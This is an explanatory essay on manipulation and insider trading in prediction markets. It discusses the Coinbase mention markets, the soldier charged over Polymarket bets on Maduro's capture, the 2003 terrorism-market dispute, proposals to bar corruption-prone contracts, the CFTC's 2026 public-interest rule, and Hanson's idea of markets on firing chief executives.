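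Real outcomes usually depend on more than two people, each with less power than Alice or Bob, so these percentages are not a guide to any actual market. But the model supports barring most of the people who decide an outcome from betting on it. Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a prediction platform that allowed such bets by design. Users called reporters voted to settle its markets and could also bet on them.

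### Paying for forecasts without rewarding sabotage

A sponsor could also change how it pays forecasters. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study payment schemes that never reward a forecaster for making things worse for the sponsor. Their examples of the problem are a market on a terrorist attack, which could encourage terrorism, and a company's market on a product release, which could encourage sabotage. They call schemes that avoid this problem principal-aligned, where the principal is the person who pays. Among proper scoring rules, which pay best on average for an honest forecast, they identify all those that are principal-aligned.

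Suppose a company pays each employee $100 minus $100 times the squared error of their forecast of whether a product will ship on time. An employee who says 10 percent gets $99 if the product is late and $19 if it ships on time, so they earn $80 more from a delay. If the company adds a $100 bonus whenever the product ships on time, the same employee gets $99 for a delay and $119 for an on-time release. No forecast now pays more for a delay than for an on-time release. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so employees still maximize their expected pay by forecasting honestly.

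Protecting against sabotage is expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay more than a scheme that ignores the problem, by an amount that grows in proportion to n. The example suggests why. Any of 50 employees might be able to delay the product, so all 50 need the bonus, and a successful release costs $5,000 in bonuses. Hanson's market maker costs the same however many people trade, because each trader pays off the one before. Protection against sabotage removes that saving, which is one of the main attractions of a market.

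Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply the idea to workers who forecast when they will finish a task. If workers are scored only on accuracy, one who predicts ten days but could finish in six does best by waiting until day ten. Bacon and colleagues describe scoring rules that remove this incentive by also deducting points for each day the task takes. The deduction must be large enough that finishing early always scores better than matching the forecast. If no task can take more than 30 days and the accuracy penalty is the squared error in days, a deduction of more than 60 points a day is enough.

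A forecaster may be able to change an event just by publishing a forecast, if people respond to it. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Ordinary proper scoring rules give higher scores, on average, for an event that is nearly certain than for a coin toss, so they reward forecasts that make the outcome more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that these rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it, in a model that includes audits.

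All of these schemes need a sponsor who knows which outcome is bad and will pay to avoid it. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders mostly bet against one another, and nobody funds a bonus. When the question is whether someone will say a particular word, it is also unclear which outcome a bonus should reward.

### The Coinbase earnings call

Kalshi and Polymarket both run "mention markets," in which people bet on whether someone will say a given word in a speech, broadcast or meeting. On October 30, 2025, people were betting on the third-quarter earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange then worth about $90 billion. At the end of the call its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told listeners he had been distracted by a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3" to get the words in before the call ended.

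Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the total bet at $84,000. Kalshi accounted for just over $80,000 and Polymarket for less than $4,000, according to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*. These are trading volumes, which count a contract each time it changes hands, so the amount at stake when Armstrong spoke was probably smaller. Traders who held NO lost their bets, while those who held YES thanked him online, and one called him a legend.

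Armstrong said the next day that it had been fun and had happened spontaneously after someone on his team posted a link in the chat. A company spokesperson described the remarks as lighthearted and said Coinbase bars employees from participating in prediction markets about the company. DL News could not determine whether Armstrong or anyone else at Coinbase had placed a bet, and no evidence of one has emerged.

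This market had very little liquidity, but in Lsusr's terms the cost of influencing it was lower still, because saying five words takes a few seconds. Armstrong also apparently enjoyed it. Lsusr's comparison of profit with cost therefore misses people who will change an outcome for amusement or to please their followers. Coinbase's ban on staff betting, the remedy that Chakraborty and Das's model supports, would not have protected the forecast either, because it only stops employees from profiting, and a chief executive can still say the words as a joke.

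The wording of the contracts made Armstrong's joke easy. A speaker can say a word at any time but can't unsay it, so a NO bet isn't safe until the call ends. The contract on the daily high in Paris had the same weakness, because a later reading can raise the high but can't lower it. A contract on how many times Armstrong said "Bitcoin," rounded to the nearest ten, would have been harder to swing with one sentence, though he could still have swung it by reading out a longer list.

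Macey and Enriques use the call to show how one person can control a contract. They argue that narrower questions are more dangerous because fewer people need to cooperate to fix the outcome. One player can't easily fix a baseball team's season record, but a pitcher controls a single pitch. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Major League pitchers with rigging pitches for bettors. Macey and Enriques would generally keep contracts this narrow off the exchanges, though they concede that bets on a celebrity's words mainly harm the exchange's reputation and people trading for amusement. Fortune (2025) treated the Coinbase episode as the week's joke, under the caption "Is market manipulation funny?"

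By the following summer the CFTC was reviewing mention markets, and Kalshi had taken down all its sports mention markets in response, according to NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026). That August the agency ordered a former White House teleprompter operator to pay $172,000 over trades on such markets, according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026). Kalshi's own surveillance staff had caught the trading. A teleprompter operator can read a speech before the audience hears it but doesn't normally choose the words, so the advantage came from knowing the words early, whereas Armstrong controlled what he said.

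## The soldier charged over bets on the capture of Maduro

Before dawn on January 3, 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife at a residence in Caracas. Prosecutors say that Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke of the Army's special forces was involved in the operation and had spent the previous week betting on it. He has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, he had advance knowledge, as the teleprompter operator did, and perhaps also some influence over the outcome, though less than Armstrong had.

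### The bets and the charges

Van Dyke worked on the operation from about December 8, 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. He had signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. On December 26 he allegedly opened a Polymarket account, and from the next day he placed about 13 bets. Each was a YES bet on one of four outcomes by January 31: Maduro out of power, US forces in Venezuela, a US invasion, or President Trump invoking war powers. The law firm Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) adds that he reached Polymarket's offshore site through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The Justice Department dates the last bet to January 26, but this must be a mistake, because the raid was long over by then. ABC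 News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) puts it on the evening of January 2, hours before the soldiers entered Venezuelan airspace.

Nearly all of the profit came from one market. The CFTC (2026), which filed its own civil complaint, alleges that he bought more than 436,000 YES contracts that Maduro would be out by January 31 and made more than $404,000. Each contract paid $1, so they must have cost about $32,000, or 7.3 cents each. A bet at that price breaks even if it wins about once in 14 tries.

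Sources disagree about the total stake. The Justice Department gives $33,034, while Skadden and ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) give $33,934, probably because of a typo. A prosecutor told the jury it was $32,000, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026), which matches the CFTC's figures for the main contract. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate by the legal scholars Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that is larger than what either agency attributes to Van Dyke and may include other people's accounts.

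| Source | Bets covered | Stake | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 13 bets in four markets | $33,034 | $409,881 |
| ABC News | The same 13 bets | $33,934 | $409,881 |
| CFTC | "Maduro out" only | About $32,000 (implied) | Over $404,000 |
| Macey and Enriques, citing Mitts and Ofir | "Maduro out" only | $38,533 | $485,346 |

Prosecutors say that Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent it through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. Three days later, after reports of unusual trading had appeared, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming to have lost access to his email. Polymarket says it flagged the trades to the authorities.

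Federal agents arrested the soldier in April. He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The maximum sentences add up to 60 years, though a judge could impose far less. Macey and Enriques call the case the first criminal prosecution in American history over insider trading in a prediction market. The CFTC's complaint is also the agency's first to use the "Eddie Murphy rule" over government information. The rule forbids trading on misappropriated government secrets and is nicknamed after the film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers pay for a stolen crop report.

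Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, and opening statements followed the next day. The defense had already tried to have the case dismissed by arguing that the contracts are not "swaps," the class of derivatives on which the charges depend. That attempt failed, but the question remains for the trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). In April one of Van Dyke's lawyers had expected few disputes over the facts, but in December another, Mark Geragos, told jurors that Van Dyke had used no secret information and had placed his bets before anyone gave the order to seize Maduro. Geragos had told a hearing a week earlier that "all of this information was out there" (The Jerusalem Post, *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*). The defense may also argue that the military's rules on such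 bets were unclear.

Even if the order came later, a planner could have had a large advantage. Suppose someone who has seen the plans thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the president will order the raid in January and an 80 percent chance that it will then succeed. A contract on Maduro's removal that costs 7 cents is worth at least 40 cents to that person. The claim that public information was enough is harder to judge. Other traders could use the same news and still sold Van Dyke's account 436,000 contracts at about 7 cents, so most of them evidently did not think the news pointed to a raid. But a small group of skilled traders regularly beats the price using public information, and the trades alone don't rule out that Van Dyke did the same.

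### Knowing about a raid and taking part in it

The Google "Year in Search" case involves only inside knowledge. In May 2026 prosecutors and the CFTC brought parallel cases against a Google software engineer who had allegedly looked up unreleased rankings of popular searches in the company's internal systems. According to Macey and Enriques, the engineer traded 23 related contracts with nearly perfect accuracy and made about $1.2 million. They point out that an employee who sees a finished ranking may know how a contract will pay out without being able to change it.

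Suppose Ana has read the plans for a raid, has no influence over it, and correctly estimates a 40 percent chance that it will succeed by January 31. She buys YES and pushes the price from 7 cents to 40. Her trading doesn't change the raid's chance of success, so it makes the price more accurate.

Ben chooses the date. If nobody could bet, he would be equally likely to pick January or February, depending on which looked safer. Suppose he owns 436,000 YES contracts. They are worth $348,800 on average if he picks a January raid with an 80 percent chance of success, and nothing if he picks February 1. He picks January, and the price rises to 80 cents. That price is also accurate, but his bet has changed the event, and soldiers may have to fly in worse weather as a result. People watching the price could not tell his trades from Ana's.

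Van Dyke's alleged position is closer to Ana's, though he wasn't a bystander. Fisher (2026) reports in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* that he took part in the raid, leaving from the assault ship USS Iwo Jima. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that prosecutors have a photograph of him on a ship's deck afterwards, in fatigues and carrying a rifle. He is charged with misusing information, and the published accounts contain no allegation that he altered the operation. As a master sergeant, he would not have decided whether the United States captured Maduro.

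Even a smaller influence could have been worth money. With 436,000 contracts, each percentage point added to the chance of success by January 31 was worth $4,360. A YES bet would mostly have rewarded him for following his orders, but it would also have rewarded going ahead when a delay into February was more prudent.

A team member who bet NO would profit if the operation failed. The profit would have been small at the prices in Van Dyke's case, because NO cost about 93 cents and a $32,000 stake could win only about $2,400. But if insiders had pushed YES to 60 cents, NO would have cost 40 cents and the same stake could have won $48,000. Informed buying therefore improves the forecast but also makes sabotage more profitable.

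### Whether the price could have warned Maduro

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that the trades had endangered American service members. The trades could have done this by raising the price before the raid, if someone in Caracas had noticed. But Macey and Enriques, drawing on Mitts and Ofir, report that the bets had no noticeable effect on the price, and according to the Justice Department, the first reports of unusual trading came shortly after the operation became public.

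The trades were another possible warning. Polymarket records them on a public blockchain, where anyone could see that a new account was buying hundreds of thousands of contracts on an unlikely event. Suppose a Venezuelan analyst puts the chance of a raid in the coming month at 7 percent, and that suspicious bets appear before half of all raids but in only 5 percent of months without one. After seeing such bets, the analyst should raise the estimate to about 43 percent.

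There is some evidence that suspicious bets are that informative. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes the group's earlier finding that more than half of long-shot bets on Polymarket's military and defense markets won. The group counted bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, so no more than 35 percent should have won if the prices were right. Some of the winners may just have been quick to read the news. The group also found that high-volume traders and automated accounts copy the bets of likely insiders, which would push the price further.

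A jump in the price of the Maduro contract would have given Venezuela's government only a vague warning. The contract covered all of January, so its price couldn't show which night the capture was planned for, and the government already had public reasons to expect trouble. A daily contract would be far more dangerous, because a jump in its price would reveal the date.

A market price that warns the target of a raid also changes the raid's chance of success. A raid might have an 80 percent chance of success as a surprise but only 30 percent if the target has been alerted. An insider who knows the raid will happen tomorrow and pushes the price to 80 cents may alert the target, leaving contracts that cost up to 80 cents worth only 30. A careful insider therefore buys slowly and keeps the price low, which protects the raid but leaves the public with a bad forecast.

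In a similar case in Israel, Tel Aviv prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian in February 2026 for using classified operational plans to bet on Polymarket. The charges were security offenses, bribery and obstruction of justice rather than a financial crime.

### How common insider trading is

Gómez-Cram and colleagues searched 1.72 million Polymarket accounts for likely insiders. According to Macey and Enriques, the researchers looked for accounts that combined implausibly good records in markets where inside information was likely to exist, suspicious timing, and a willingness to buy at almost any price. They flagged 967 accounts, which accounted for 0.2 percent of the trading volume and 1.3 percent of the profits and were active in 6 percent of markets.

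If the volume share applies to the $13.7 billion of trading that City AM gives for the dataset, likely insiders traded about $27 million. The estimate could be too high, because a flagged account may belong to someone skilled or lucky. It could also be far too low, because someone who bets once on a single secret leaves hardly any record to test, and an insider can spread bets across several accounts. Mitts and Ofir therefore warn against treating it as an upper limit. The study does catch some one-time traders, since the suspect accounts opened days before the event and stopped trading right after it, much as Van Dyke's allegedly did.

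Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading is rare on prediction markets and common on stock markets, citing estimates that it occurs before one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because 6 percent of prediction markets is slightly more than one in twenty. The studies use different methods, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of market has more insider trading.

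*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a broader search for suspicious bets, covering February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet (a trader's cryptocurrency account) and a market, because an insider may know about only one event. The score rises if the bet is large compared with other people's bets or the same trader's usual ones, if it is profitable, if it comes shortly before the event and if it is all on one side. The screen flagged 210,718 pairs as suspicious, with a 69.9 percent win rate, which they put more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

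That number raised suspicion of insider trading on a huge scale, but comparing the traders' win rate with the prices they paid weakened it. People who buy contracts at 75 cents should win about 75 percent of the time without inside information. In figures that Macey and Enriques take from the August 2026 version of the paper, the flagged traders held the winning side in 75.03 percent of resolved cases, about 0.7 percentage points more than the 74.35 percent implied by the prices they had paid. Profit was also one of the five signals, so the screen was bound to select some winners.

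Pairs with scores above 200 earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while those with lower scores earned $52.8 million less. If the pool contains many insiders, they probably have high scores, along with the best analysts and the luckiest gamblers. Mitts and Ofir say that their screen does not measure how common insider trading is and that trading data can't show whether anyone broke a duty.

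The same limit applies to single episodes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Associated Press reported in April 2026 that a group of new Polymarket accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on April 7. The timing is suspicious, and the blockchain shows when the accounts bought and how much they made, but investigators would still have to find out who owned them, what the owners knew and whether they had promised to keep it secret.

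### Whether insiders should trade

Hanson's case for betting markets depends on paying the people who know most to trade, and insiders often know most. He would even let decision-makers trade, to correct biased conditional prices. Macey and Enriques apply similar reasoning to the law. They argue that informed traders should stay in event markets because these markets would be worthless if their prices carried no information, whereas a stock market with noisy prices would still raise money for companies.

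They use the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize as an example. The winner's contract rose from about 2 percent to 70 percent in the hours before the announcement, and they think the market worked as it should. If somebody leaked the name, that is a problem for the Norwegian institution that failed to keep its secret, but the price was still accurate. They would punish the breach of confidence and leave other informed traders alone, which is roughly the CFTC's existing rule. If the law instead required all traders to have the same information, a trader with a private weather model could be breaking it.

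The benefit in the Nobel example was small, however, because readers learned the winner's name only a few hours early and probably few of them had any use for it. The Maduro bets benefited the public even less because they hardly moved the price. If they had moved it enough to inform the public, they would also have informed Maduro, who had the most to gain from the forecast.

Macey and Enriques accept that classified information is a special case. They compare a soldier who bets on an operation to one who sells the plans to a foreign intelligence service, and they say that nothing in their argument defends such a bet. They would also keep contracts off the exchanges if listing them creates strong incentives to disclose secrets, by analogy with the law against insuring a stranger's life. So they and their critics largely agree about Van Dyke's alleged conduct. The two sides disagree about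 people who have an advantage like the Google engineer's but have broken no promise.

Existing fraud law may also leave gaps. Macey and Enriques discuss two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers New York. One held that confidential government information about the substance and timing of an agency's decisions is not "property" under the wire fraud law, which could complicate the wire fraud charge against Van Dyke. The other overturned the conviction of an executive who had traded digital assets knowing in advance which ones the company would feature on its website. It held that secret business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the business, which could help a defendant like the Google engineer. These decisions affect the commodities charges less because those charges depend on a breach of duty.

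Another objection to insider trading is that it drives away ordinary traders. The people who bet against Van Dyke's account on the main contract risked about $404,000 to win about $32,000. Macey and Enriques reply that gamblers who leave lose some entertainment, and that exchanges will protect their customers because they earn fees from trading. But they also say that ordinary traders' losses pay the skilled minority who make prices accurate. If ordinary traders left, the forecasts would get worse too. Insiders currently seem to be a small part of the problem. The flagged accounts took 1.3 percent of profits, so ordinary traders lose far more to skilled outsiders. The danger is greater in markets that insiders favor, where cautious traders may refuse to take the other side of a bet.

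Insiders may also hold information back. Macey and Enriques argue that in company law, managers who may trade on their own news have a reason to delay announcing it until they have finished buying. An official who plans to resign on Friday and is still buying YES at 10 cents has the same reason to tell nobody, or to wait until Monday. While the buying lasts, the public knows less than it would have without the market. Managers can also profit from bad news as easily as good, which weakens their reason to prevent it. The remedy therefore has to cover people with power over an event as well as those who know about it.

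In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from betting on their own races, athletes from betting on their own leagues and employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. Lawmakers in Washington have proposed at least eight bills, two of which would stop federal officials and their staff from betting on nonpublic information. Rules like these are hard to enforce against someone who uses a virtual private network to reach an offshore site. Polymarket has increased its monitoring since Van Dyke's arrest, but he had allegedly nearly emptied his account on the day of the raid.

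## The 2003 terrorism market and the rules on which bets may be listed

Besides banning insiders, another response is to refuse to list certain bets. The best-known dispute over this dates from July 2003, when the US Defense Department was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have forecast events in the Middle East. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference on July 28, and the department cancelled it the next day.

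### What the market would have traded

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative military research, funded the project, and Hanson helped design it. Most of the planned contracts were dull. Traders would have forecast quarterly measures for each of eight countries, such as military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with some wider totals, including US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. But a sample screen on the project's website showed more lurid examples, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Macey and Enriques mention another that members of Congress saw, a biological weapons attack on Israel.

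Critics concentrated on these examples. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in the Los Angeles Times of moral hazard, which arises when a financial arrangement tempts people to cause the event it pays for. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, said the program "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism." Reason magazine defended the project, arguing that traders' profits might buy valuable intelligence and quoting Hanson on the accuracy of election and weather markets. This defense doesn't address Daschle's objection, which was about events that traders can cause.

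The blogger Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, complained that the critics had attacked a plan that only superficially resembled the real one. His complaint is mostly fair, but Daschle's charge did apply to part of the project. A terrorist cell can't do much to Egypt's economic growth, but it could change the number of Western casualties in a quarter. Macey and Enriques also think the charge was true of only some contracts. They would forbid a bet on a biological attack but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran.

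### Whether a market would pay for attacks

Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if a bombing happens. A group planning the bombing could buy 10,000 contracts for $200 and collect $10,000 afterwards. The money might help a group that would have attacked anyway, or tempt someone who would not have. Jim Bell's 1990s essay *Assassination Politics* took the idea further by advocating anonymous payments to whoever correctly "predicted" the date of a named person's death.

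Hanson replied in *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006), which defends markets on the attacks themselves. According to Peter, Hanson argues that useful information about how terrorists choose methods and targets is scattered among many people and that a market might reveal it. Peter finds this somewhat plausible, but thinks markets would be far more useful for forecasting how changes in security budgets affect the harm from terrorism.

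Part of Hanson's answer on moral hazard is that the stakes can be so small that few people would carry out an attack for the money. In his automated market, the most a trader can earn by buying YES and causing the event is b ln(1/p), the same limit that applied to Lsusr's blog post. If b is $100 and the price starts at 5 cents, the limit is about $300. The limit rises slowly as the bets become more detailed. If the market covers a million equally likely combinations of target, method and date, someone who knows the right one can earn at most $1,382.

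A bet also gives away information. An attacker who buys YES raises the price, and the authorities can see the rise. Suppose a group values a successful attack at $1 million, and its bet raises the chance that police stop the attack by 5 percentage points. The bet then lowers the attack's expected value to the group by $50,000, far more than the group could win in a small market.

Hanson also considered hiding prices from the public, because a public price could show attackers which targets look exposed or alert them that someone has discovered their plot. But traders correct errors by looking at the price, so a market that hides it from them loses much of this correction.

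Small stakes create a different problem by making deception cheap. A group planning an attack could buy NO to make the attack look unlikely. If it pushes the YES price from 5 cents to 1 cent and then attacks, it loses b ln 5, which is $161 if b is $100 and $16,094 if b is $10,000. Raising b makes the deception more expensive but also increases the possible reward for an attack, to about $30,000 when b is $10,000.

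### The same defense in a larger market

Hanson was defending a market far smaller than today's. Macey and Enriques report that federally registered exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. The total value of outstanding contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform is still below $500 million, which is tiny for a financial market. But moral hazard depends on how much one account can win on one event. The account that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke won more than $404,000 on Maduro's removal. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 plot cost a similar amount, between $400,000 and $500,000.

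A larger market also makes a bet less conspicuous. In Hanson's automated market, an order for 10,000 YES contracts raises the price from 5 cents to 12.5 cents if the liquidity parameter b is $10,000, but only to 5.5 cents if b is $100,000. So as a market grows, an attacker can earn more while revealing less. The Maduro bets, for example, hardly moved the price.

Defenders can reply that the stock market already lets people profit from disasters. Someone planning to attack an airline could bet against its shares, yet the September 11 commission found no evidence that anyone with advance knowledge had done so. This suggests that terrorists rarely try to profit from their attacks by trading. It is weaker evidence about people who mainly want money, and the threats against the Israeli journalist show that some bettors will at least threaten violence over a large position. However, no case is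 known in which someone attacked people to win an event contract.

### Three kinds of manipulation

Macey and Enriques would keep the most dangerous contracts off the exchanges. They begin with the kinds of manipulation that lawyers distinguish in any market. One is information-based manipulation, which means lying to move a price. Their example is Andrew Left, a stock commentator whom a federal court found guilty in June 2026 after prosecutors alleged that his public recommendations contradicted his own trades. Ordinary fraud law covers such lies. The CFTC's case against George Santos also depended on his misleading posts, not on his power to decide whether to attend the speech.

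Trade-based manipulation uses trades to mislead. A trader may buy from himself to fake activity, or buy up almost all of an asset to dictate its price. Macey and Enriques think such manipulation rarely distorts prediction market prices. Nobody can corner the supply of an event contract, because an exchange can create more at no cost. Fake trading is still common, since some platforms reward busy accounts and high volume attracts publicity. They cite an estimate that fake trades made up about a quarter of the historical volume on the leading platform, so headline trading figures overstate the amount of real betting.

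The legal name for outcome manipulation is action-based manipulation. For example, a trader might bet against a company and then burn down its warehouse. This is very rare in stock markets because one person can seldom do enough damage to a large company. Event contracts are more vulnerable because a single referee, candidate or engineer can sometimes decide the outcome.

### Corruption-prone contracts and the 1774 Act

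Macey and Enriques call an event contract corruption-prone if its payoff depends on events that a participant can materially influence, personally or through people under their influence. The definition doesn't require any intent to cheat. Their examples include contracts on one person's conduct, as well as bets on a website outage, a delayed flight or a power blackout, which an employee or even an outsider could cause.

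They propose a presumption against listing such contracts, and against listing contracts that have little forecasting value and concern seriously harmful events. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as independent verification, a ban on trading by the people involved, or a limit on how much each customer may hold. They would also allow contracts that businesses need for hedging, or protecting themselves against a loss. For example, only twelve people vote on US interest rates, but a bank may need to insure itself against their decision.

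"Materially influence" is a vague test, because a determined criminal can influence almost anything. The test would be more precise if it compared the greatest possible profit with the lowest cost of causing the event, as Lsusr does. A limit of 5,000 contracts per customer keeps each person's winnings below $5,000. That is probably too little to make an engineer black out a city, but it might be enough to make a pitcher throw one bad pitch. The limit would fail if one person could open many accounts.

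The proposal is modeled on insurance law. Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774 voided a life insurance policy if it was a wager or if the person it benefited had no interest in the insured life, and it limited the payout to the value of that interest. Lawyers call this requirement an insurable interest. Suppose Ana's house is worth $300,000 and she insures it for that amount. A fire leaves her no richer. If she could insure it for $600,000, a fire would earn her $300,000. If Ben, a stranger, could insure it, he would profit from any fire. Someone who buys YES on a terrorist attack is usually in Ben's position, although a hotel owner who would lose guests after an attack is closer to Ana's.

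Requiring an insurable interest for every bet would end most speculation, since Ana has no such interest in Saturday's rain. Macey and Enriques avoid this by applying the analogy only where a contract rewards people for causing the event. Insurance law is also less strict than it sounds. American courts let someone with a valid life insurance policy sell it to a stranger, who then gains if the insured person dies early. And an insurer knows whose life it covers and who will collect, whereas an event contract can change owners many times in a day.

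### Banning the contract or punishing the conduct

According to Macey and Enriques, the legal scholars Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh favor the alternative. They would treat outcome manipulation as an automatic violation and rely on aggressive enforcement after the fact. This preserves more forecasts, but it works only if investigators catch enough people. Suppose a pitcher can make $20,000 by throwing one bad pitch, and investigators catch one such pitcher in 20 and take back the winnings. The pitcher gains $19,000 on average before any penalty, so the penalty would have to be more than $380,000 to make the crime unprofitable. Investigators may catch fewer than one in 20, because a deliberate bad pitch looks like an accidental one.

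Trading penalties do even less to deter attacks. Someone willing to kill for money already risks life in prison, so a further penalty adds almost no deterrent. Refusing to list the contract removes the trading profit without requiring anyone to detect a plot or prove a motive.

Excluding a category of contracts means losing the forecasts those contracts would have produced. A forecast of a single pitch is worth almost nothing, but one of a missile strike on Kyiv could be worth a good deal, because a reliable price might help a family decide whether to leave. Macey and Enriques regard prediction markets as a modest public good, so they see little loss in excluding some contracts. People who share Hanson's hopes for these markets will consider the loss greater.

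### The CFTC's new test

A 2000 law lets US exchanges list most new contracts without review if they certify that the contracts are lawful, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. In 2010 Congress let the CFTC block event contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if they are contrary to the public interest.

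The agency's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, and nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). On June 12, 2026, the agency proposed replacing the ban with a review of individual contracts. The agency would consider whether a contract involves one of the five activities and, if so, whether listing the contract is contrary to the public interest.

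Under the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a contract involves an activity if the event that settles it occurs within that activity. It gives these examples:

| What settles the contract | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| An Islamic State attack kills more than ten civilians in Baghdad | Yes, terrorism |
| US airports introduce stricter security screening | No |
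| Russia strikes Kyiv with a missile or drone | Yes, war |
| The price of oil closes above $120 a barrel | No |
| Maduro leaves office by a certain date, by any means | Yes, assassination |
| Maduro leaves office through electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death | No |

The last two rows show that an exchange can sometimes save a contract by rewording it, but the rewording does not remove the reward for murder. Suppose YES on the reworded contract costs 60 cents because the leader seems likely to resign. An assassin can buy NO for 40 cents and collect $1 after the killing, because none of the listed departures can then happen. Refunding all bets after a violent death would take away that profit, but it would help anyone holding a losing bet. Settling the contract at its last price before the killing would remove both rewards, provided that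 nobody had pushed the price first.

In the public-interest stage, the CFTC weighs a contract's value for forecasting, its vulnerability to manipulation and the exchange's ability to police it. It favors contracts on aggregate sports results over those on pure luck or one person's actions. A contract on a city's crime rate may pass, but one on a particular crime probably won't. The CFTC considers contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to fail. It worries that they could encourage violence and leak secrets, and that an attacker could buy NO to divert attention from a target. It also argues that their prices carry little information because the people who know most may not trade.

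That last argument is stronger for some events than others. Skilled outsiders can often study visible preparations for a war, such as troop movements, but a bombing by a small cell may leave nothing public to analyze. The agency also says that a private expert who uncovers an assassination plot should tell the authorities instead of trading. Few people would disagree, but Hanson's case depends on scraps of information that nobody would think worth reporting.

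The proposal had support from industry and academics. PTG (2026), which represents trading firms, welcomed its emphasis on contracts that are hard to manipulate and on verifiable settlement data, and preferred targeted rules to broad bans. Macey and Enriques also approve of deciding at the listing stage which contracts to allow. But they object to counting the possible misuse of nonpublic information against a contract, unless a leak would do extraordinary harm or the people with the information also control the event or its settlement.

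The CFTC approved its final rule on event contracts on December 4, 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It published the rule five days later, and the rule takes effect on February 8, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Final Rule Sets Public Interest Test for Prediction Markets*, 2026). Misuse of confidential information remains a factor in the public interest test. The agency expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail the test "in the overwhelming majority of cases" (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

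The review may be too slow for short contracts. It must begin within 10 days of listing and can last 90 days. If the agency issues no order by the end, the contract may stay on the exchange. A bet on whether a missile will hit a city this week would be over before the exchange had to answer the agency's concerns. The rule could still deter exchanges from listing such a bet if they expect to lose the review.

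It applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC, however, so it would not have removed the Maduro contract from Polymarket's offshore site.

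## Would firing the chief executive raise the share price?

A contract can pass every test in the CFTC's rule and still mislead the people who consult it. One example is a bet on a company's share price that is cancelled unless the board fires the chief executive. The bet doesn't reward violence, and a small investor can do little to rig the result, but even an accurate price can lead the board to the wrong choice.

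The idea dates from Hanson's *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, published in April 1996. Hanson complained that boards rarely hold chief executives to account, partly because the executives often nominate the directors, and noted that a company's value often jumps when an unaccountable chief executive dies. Hanson proposed a second market in each company's shares, where trades would count only if the chief executive stepped down within a year. If shares there cost consistently and significantly more than ordinary shares, that would mean informed traders thought the company would be better off under someone else, while a lack of trading would give no signal.

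In the better-known version, each company has two markets, one conditional on the chief executive leaving and one on the chief executive staying, and the board compares their prices. In 2014 Hanson wanted to run such markets for the Fortune 500 companies, based on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. Starting them would cost about $1 million, according to *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Nobody has built them, as FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* points out.

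### An example with a hidden loss

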